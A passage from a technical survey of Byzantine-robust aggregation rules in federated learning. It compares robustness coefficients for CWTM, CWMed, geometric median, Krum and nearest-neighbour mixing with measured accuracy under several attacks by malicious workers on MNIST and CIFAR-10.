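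With five Byzantine workers among 100, this floor is 0.056 for $\hat f=5$ and 0.27 for $\hat f=20$. With no Byzantine workers, the floor for $\hat f=20$ is still 0.25.

Chen and colleagues use Krum after NNM and prove an upper bound of $\kappa\le84\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$, or 22 for $\hat f=20$. CWTM has a much smaller upper bound. By the earlier sorting argument, its output lies between the average of the $n-f-\hat f$ smallest honest values and the average of the $n-f-\hat f$ largest. The subset bound then gives a squared error of at most $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$ times the honest variance, so CWTM matches the lower bound exactly for every $\hat f\ge f$.

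With $\hat f=49$, CWTM averages the two middle values of 100, so it is the same as CWMed. The result above therefore also gives CWMed's exact coefficient with five Byzantine workers, $49/46\approx1.07$, which is the lower end of the range found earlier.

Overestimating the number of Byzantine workers harms training too. Chen and colleagues construct losses for which the long-run squared gradient is at least $\hat fG^2/(n-f-\hat f)$ with any rule built for $\hat f$, provided that the parameters move at all. The Byzantine workers in this example follow the protocol, so the error comes entirely from designing the rule to tolerate $\hat f$ of them. Overestimating also reduces the heterogeneity that training can withstand. With CWTM and five Byzantine workers, the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ allows $B^2$ up to 18 for $\hat f=5$ but only up to 3.75 for $\hat f=20$.

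Underestimating $f$ can be far worse. Suppose $\hat f=4$, the 95 honest workers all send 0, and five Byzantine workers send a huge number $U$. CWTM drops four copies of $U$ and averages the fifth with 91 zeros, so it returns $U/92$. The honest variance is zero, so no κ can bound this error, which grows without limit as $U$ does. For every $\hat f<f$, Chen and colleagues give a robust rule and a set of losses for which training diverges at any constant learning rate. CWMed and GM avoid this mistake because they have no $\hat f$ to set, and their coefficients hold for any $f<n/2$.

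Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and CWTM as the aggregation rule. The Byzantine workers sent random noise, and the honest workers took 49 or 98 steps on their own data between rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 10.

| Assumed $\hat f$ | No Byzantine workers, very different data | No Byzantine workers, similar data | Four Byzantine workers, very different data | Four Byzantine workers, similar data |
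|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

If the server assumes three attackers when there are actually four, training fails even if the attackers only send random noise. If it assumes seven, performance drops by less than two points when the workers hold similar data, but by 11 points when their data are very different. This pattern matches the theory, in which the floor is multiplied by $G^2$. If $f$ is uncertain, the server should therefore use a high estimate when the workers hold similar data. With very different data, overestimating $f$ lowers performance much more, so a better estimate is worth some effort.

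### Faster methods

The (G,B) argument uses only one fact about the aggregate, namely that

$$\|R_t-g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Optimization theorists call a gradient estimate with such an error an inexact gradient oracle, and have studied it without reference to attackers. Gaucher and colleagues use this connection to apply existing results on inexact gradients, particularly those on acceleration, to Byzantine training.

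Suppose the honest loss is strongly convex, so that it curves upward at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. Gradient descent then needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number $L/\mu$. Accelerated methods, which combine the current gradient with information from earlier steps, need a number proportional to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, but they also accumulate errors.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that an accelerated method can keep its speed and still reach a final loss within order $\kappa G^2/\mu$ of the minimum, the same order as gradient descent. Their proof requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below 1/16 and at most about $\sqrt{\mu/L}$, whereas gradient descent only needs it to be below 1. Earlier analyses required $\kappa B^2$ to be about $\mu/L$ or less. If $\kappa B^2$ is between $\sqrt{\mu/L}$ and 1/16, the accelerated method still converges but loses part of its speed advantage.

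With a condition number of 400, acceleration cuts the number of iterations from order 400 to order 20, although each iteration needs two aggregated gradients. It also lowers the limit on $B^2$, which for CWTM in the running case falls from 18 to about 0.9. If $B^2$ is as large as convexity allows (order $L/\mu$), the tolerable Byzantine fraction falls from order 1/400 to order 1/8,000. These conditions are sufficient, so an accelerated method may work even when they are not met.

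A second method in the same paper, PIGS, also reduces the number of rounds but does not tighten the limit on Byzantine workers so severely. The server needs a stand-in for the honest loss that it can evaluate without communicating, either computed from its own small dataset or taken from one trusted worker. In each round, the server minimizes this stand-in, corrected by the aggregated gradient. The number of rounds is proportional to $\Delta/\mu$, where $\Delta$ bounds the difference in curvature between the stand-in and the honest loss. If all workers draw $m$ examples from the same source, $\Delta$ shrinks roughly like $L/\sqrt m$. The method needs trusted data or a trusted worker, which the usual Byzantine setting does not provide.

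In the paper's tests on MNIST, gradient descent was clearly the slowest method. PIGS withstood attacks about as well as gradient descent. The accelerated methods tolerated fewer Byzantine workers, as the theory predicts.

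## Comparing certificates with measured attacks

A robustness coefficient bounds a rule's error in one round on the most damaging list of vectors. Someone choosing a rule usually cares more about the trained model's accuracy under attack. A 2023 experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows that rules can rank differently on these two measures.

### A test with five attacks

They trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. They divided the images very unevenly, so that many workers held mostly one or a few digits. Each run lasted 800 rounds, with batches of 25 images and worker momentum of $\beta=0.9$, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy. The Byzantine workers carried out one of five attacks:

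- **ALIE**, from *A Little Is Enough*: they send the honest mean plus $\eta$ times the honest standard deviation in each coordinate.
- **FOE**, from *Fall of Empires*: they send $1-\eta$ times the honest mean.
- **Sign flipping**: they send the honest mean with its sign reversed.
- **Label flipping**: they compute gradients on mislabeled images, with each digit $l$ labeled as $9-l$.
- **Mimic**: they all copy one honest worker.

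For ALIE and FOE, the attackers tried a range of values of $\eta$ in every round and used the one that pushed the server's output farthest from the honest mean. The table gives the percent accuracy on test images.

| Method | ALIE | FOE | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 | 10.19 |
| Bucketing, Krum | 44.78 | 36.10 | 56.21 | 47.54 | 94.92 | 36.10 |
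| NNM, Krum | 78.30 | 70.07 | 93.07 | 82.44 | 97.69 | 70.07 |
| GM | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 | 57.86 |
| Bucketing, GM | 39.83 | 44.73 | 96.22 | 91.30 | 97.68 | 39.83 |
| NNM, GM | 81.26 | 75.27 | 94.23 | 86.33 | 97.17 | 75.27 |
| CWMed | 68.74 | 19.48 | 33.34 | 27.96 | 64.01 | 19.48 |
| Bucketing, CWMed | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 | 42.80 |
| NNM, CWMed | 80.52 | 75.20 | 93.42 | 85.10 | 97.38 | 75.20 |
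| CWTM | 76.16 | 69.96 | 36.87 | 27.45 | 89.83 | 27.45 |
| Bucketing, CWTM | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 | 42.80 |
| NNM, CWTM | 79.04 | 79.91 | 94.75 | 84.78 | 96.02 | 79.04 |

These figures are generous because each is based on the best accuracy a run reached in its 800 rounds, so a model that learned and then collapsed still scores well. The last column is the lowest of the five averages, and individual runs may have done worse. The reported spread between seeds was as large as 21 percentage points.

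Even so, NNM clearly helps. It gave every base rule its best worst-case result, and for Krum, CWMed and CWTM it was best under every attack. Without NNM, Krum did no better than random guessing under ALIE. GM was the only rule for which NNM was sometimes not the best option, but GM without NNM did badly under FOE and sign flipping. Allouah and colleagues report the same pattern when workers compute full gradients, so sampling noise does not explain it.

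### What the coefficients predicted

The next table compares the worst-case accuracies with the coefficients for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The "2023 κ" columns use the formulas that Allouah and colleagues published with the experiment. The "best bounds" columns use the sharper results derived in earlier sections.

| Rule | 2023 κ | Best bounds on κ* | Accuracy | 2023 κ with NNM | Best bounds with NNM | Accuracy with NNM |
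|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWTM | 3.9 | 0.44 | 27.45 | 11.9 | 1.78 to 3.6 | 79.04 |
| CWMed | 8.3 | 1.6 | 19.48 | 23.0 | 1.78 to 6.4 | 75.20 |
| GM | 8.3 | 1.6 to 8.3 | 57.86 | 23.0 | 1.78 to 20.5 | 75.27 |
| Krum | 8.7 | 1.6 to 5.6 | 10.19 | 23.8 | 1.78 to 16.2 | 70.07 |

Among the rules without NNM, the 2023 coefficients rank CWTM first, GM and CWMed tied for second, and Krum last. The measured order is the same, except that GM beat CWTM by 30 points. The coefficients are much less accurate at predicting the effect of NNM. With NNM, Krum's certified coefficient nearly triples, yet its worst-case accuracy rose from 10% to 70%.

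*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses the earlier condition under which the NNM formula gives an improvement, and concludes that NNM helps against a small fraction of attackers. For Krum in this test, the condition holds only up to a fraction of about 0.10, but the actual fraction was 0.24. NNM can evidently help at attacker fractions well above the limit where its proved bound stops improving.

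According to the 2023 formulas, bucketing should harm all four rules. Buckets of two roughly halve the honest variance, but up to four of the nine buckets can be contaminated, which multiplies the coefficients by 3.5 to 31. In the test, bucketing worsened the worst case only for GM.

Loose constants are part of the reason. Chen and colleagues bound the coefficient of NNM followed by Krum by $56f/(n-2f)$ and describe this as matching the universal lower bound of $f/(n-2f)$. The bounds match up to a constant factor, but in this test they are 24.9 and 0.44, a gap wide enough to allow almost any ranking of well-designed rules.

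However, better proofs cannot remove the disagreement. CWTM's exact coefficient is 0.44 and GM's is at least 1.6, so CWTM is better in the worst case, although GM was far more accurate in the test. NNM also worsens the worst case of CWTM and CWMed at this Byzantine fraction, raising their exact coefficients from 0.44 and 1.6 to at least 1.78. Since the certificates are correct about the worst lists, the likely explanation is that training under these attacks rarely produced lists like them.

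### Lists that the attacks did not produce

The list that gives NNM its lower bound of 1.78 has four honest workers at $-1$, nine at 0 and four Byzantine workers just below $+1$. Attackers can create such a list only when most honest workers are tightly clustered and a small honest minority lies to one side. They must then place their own values on the opposite side. None of the five attacks is designed to find such a minority and place values opposite it. An attack that did this would be a harder test of NNM.

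GM's lower bound comes from a list in which every honest vector is at one of two points. Gradients in a large model can differ in many directions at once, and GM performs much better on such inputs. Suppose the 13 honest vectors differ only by independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in each of very many coordinates, and the four Byzantine workers all send the same vector, with a huge number in every coordinate. GM's squared error is then about 0.10 times the honest variance, compared with about 0.20 for CWMed and 0.26 for CWTM. Each Byzantine vector pulls GM with the same limited force however long it is, whereas the coordinate-wise rules let the attackers shift every coordinate separately.

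This may partly explain why GM did well on MNIST. Real gradients from unevenly divided data probably lie between the two extremes.

Accuracy also depends on more than the aggregation rule. The workers in this test used momentum, and training included gradient clipping, which limits the length of gradients. Allouah and colleagues note that clipping may have made aggregation more robust, an effect that no coefficient of the aggregation rule includes.

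### Five attacks give only a lower bound on damage

Unlike a certificate, which covers everything Byzantine workers could send, an experiment covers only the attacks tested. The worst-case column is therefore an upper bound on a method's accuracy against the best possible attacker, apart from variation between runs.

The ranking can depend on which attacks are tested. If the test had included only ALIE, FOE and mimic, CWTM would have ranked above GM, as expected from its coefficient, with a worst case of 69.96% against GM's 65.61%. With ALIE alone, GM without mixing would have been the best method in the table.

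Tuning an attack does not guarantee that it is the strongest of its kind. CWTM reached 69.96% under FOE with a tuned $\eta$ but only 27.45% under sign flipping, which is the same as FOE with $\eta=2$. Either the search did not include $\eta=2$, or causing the largest error in each round does not do the most harm over 800 rounds of training. The results do not show which, but in both cases the Byzantine workers could do more damage than the tuned attack did.

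Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, object that researchers test defenses against a selection of existing attacks and do not consider an adversary who adapts to the defense. They also argue that distance is a poor measure of whether an update is malicious, because a distance-based rule that accepts updates different enough for participants to learn from one another must also accept manipulations of about that size. This second criticism also applies to (f,κ)-robustness, which limits the length of an error without accounting for its effect on the model.

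### Estimating κ from a training run

Accuracy is an indirect way to test a coefficient. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which workers are honest and can measure the aggregation error itself. Allouah and colleagues did this in the CIFAR-10 runs mentioned earlier, with 2 Byzantine workers among 17, where the error was larger with bucketing than with NNM. If $m_t^{(i)}$ is the momentum that worker $i$ sends in round $t$, $\bar m_t$ the honest mean and $R_t$ the server's output, they plot $\hat\kappa_t$, defined by

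$$\hat\kappa_t^2=\frac{\|R_t-\bar m_t\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|m_t^{(i)}-\bar m_t\|^2} .$$

The notation can mislead readers who compare the plots with a certificate. The right-hand side is the relative error that κ bounds, so a plotted value must be squared before the comparison. For example, a plotted value of 0.5 corresponds to a κ of 0.25.

Repeating the measurement requires recording the vectors that honest workers send, which are momentums if the workers use momentum. In every round, one computes the mean and variance of these vectors, then divides the squared distance between the mean and the server's output by the variance. Each round supplies one list of vectors and one choice of $S$, so the largest such ratio over all rounds, seeds and attacks is a lower bound on $\kappa^\star$.

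The largest ratio is less useful for predicting how training will go, because it may come from a single unusual round. A better summary is

$$\kappa_{\text{run}}=\frac{\sum_t\|R_t-\bar m_t\|^2}{\sum_t V_t} ,$$

where $V_t$ is the honest variance in round $t$. With full gradients, no momentum and learning rate $1/L$, the earlier descent proof needs κ only to bound the average squared error. The average squared gradient in that run is therefore at most $\kappa_{\text{run}}$ times the average honest variance, plus the usual $2L\ell_0/T$. This guarantee applies only to the run in which $\kappa_{\text{run}}$ was measured.

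In a small system, the server can bound its error without information about which workers are honest. It computes the same ratio for every possible set of $n-f$ workers and takes the largest. Since the true honest set is among them, the actual relative error in that round cannot be higher. The earlier table for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is a small example. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, there are 2,380 sets to check. With 100 workers and 75 million sets, the calculation is too slow to run in every round.

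NNM also achieved better accuracy on CIFAR-10. With moderately different data, bucketing followed by GM or CWMed stayed close to 10% under ALIE, the level of random guessing. With more similar data, bucketing with CWMed was still at 10% and bucketing with GM barely reached 30%. Bucketing with Krum did better than either, although on MNIST it had the lowest worst-case accuracy of the bucketed methods. Label flipping was a much weaker attack, and every method learned despite it. The 2023 formula again predicted that NNM would harm Krum, with a coefficient of 8.5 instead of 6.9.

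### Certified rules that failed without momentum

Earlier experiments show what can go wrong when κ is finite but the honest vectors are very noisy. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested six rules with (f,λ) certificates, along with CGE and centered clipping, which have none. They did 7,560 runs using three image datasets, four attacks and six levels of momentum. All workers drew from the same data.

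In the highlighted runs, 5 of 15 workers were Byzantine on MNIST and 5 of 25 on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, attackers could seriously damage training even when the server used a certified rule, most clearly with the ALIE attack. With momentum at $\beta=0.99$, the certified rules consistently came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

These failures are consistent with the certificates. With 5 Byzantine workers among 15, CWTM's exact coefficient is 1, so its squared error can be as large as the honest variance. Without momentum, that variance includes all the sampling noise, which may be much larger than the squared gradient. Momentum reduces the noise but leaves κ unchanged. A certificate's practical value therefore depends on the honest variance as well as κ, and a small κ is little help if the workers use small batches and no momentum.

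Of the two uncertified rules, CGE did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. The other, centered clipping, withstood ALIE with $\beta=0.99$ but did very poorly against label flipping, while with $\beta=0.9$ it could perform well. A rule without a certificate therefore will not necessarily fail in a given test.

### Tests from 2025

More recent results support the 2023 findings on NNM. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) tested Krum and MultiKrum with 40 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and data divided as unevenly as in the MNIST test. NNM improved resilience under every attack, both with ordinary gradients and with zeroth-order optimization, in which workers estimate gradients from loss values. The 2023 formulas again imply that NNM should do harm, because it raises Krum's coefficient from 9 to 26.7.

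*ProDiGy* (2025) states that NNM requires more computation than bucketing but improves robustness more. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes NNM as too computationally demanding for large-scale training. For a system of 17 or 40 workers, however, the measured gains make NNM the better default of the two mixing methods.

The coefficients do predict the results correctly for Krum and MultiKrum. Bareilles and colleagues cite four papers, three of them from 2025, that all found MultiKrum more robust and faster to train than Krum. Their own numerical section plots bounds and contains no training runs. For the plotted case of 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the sharper bounds derived earlier put MultiKrum's coefficient between 0.50 and 0.56 when it averages 90 inputs, while Krum's is at least 1.2. These ranges are far apart, whereas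 the 2023 coefficients for GM, CWMed and Krum in the MNIST test were nearly equal and came from upper bounds alone.
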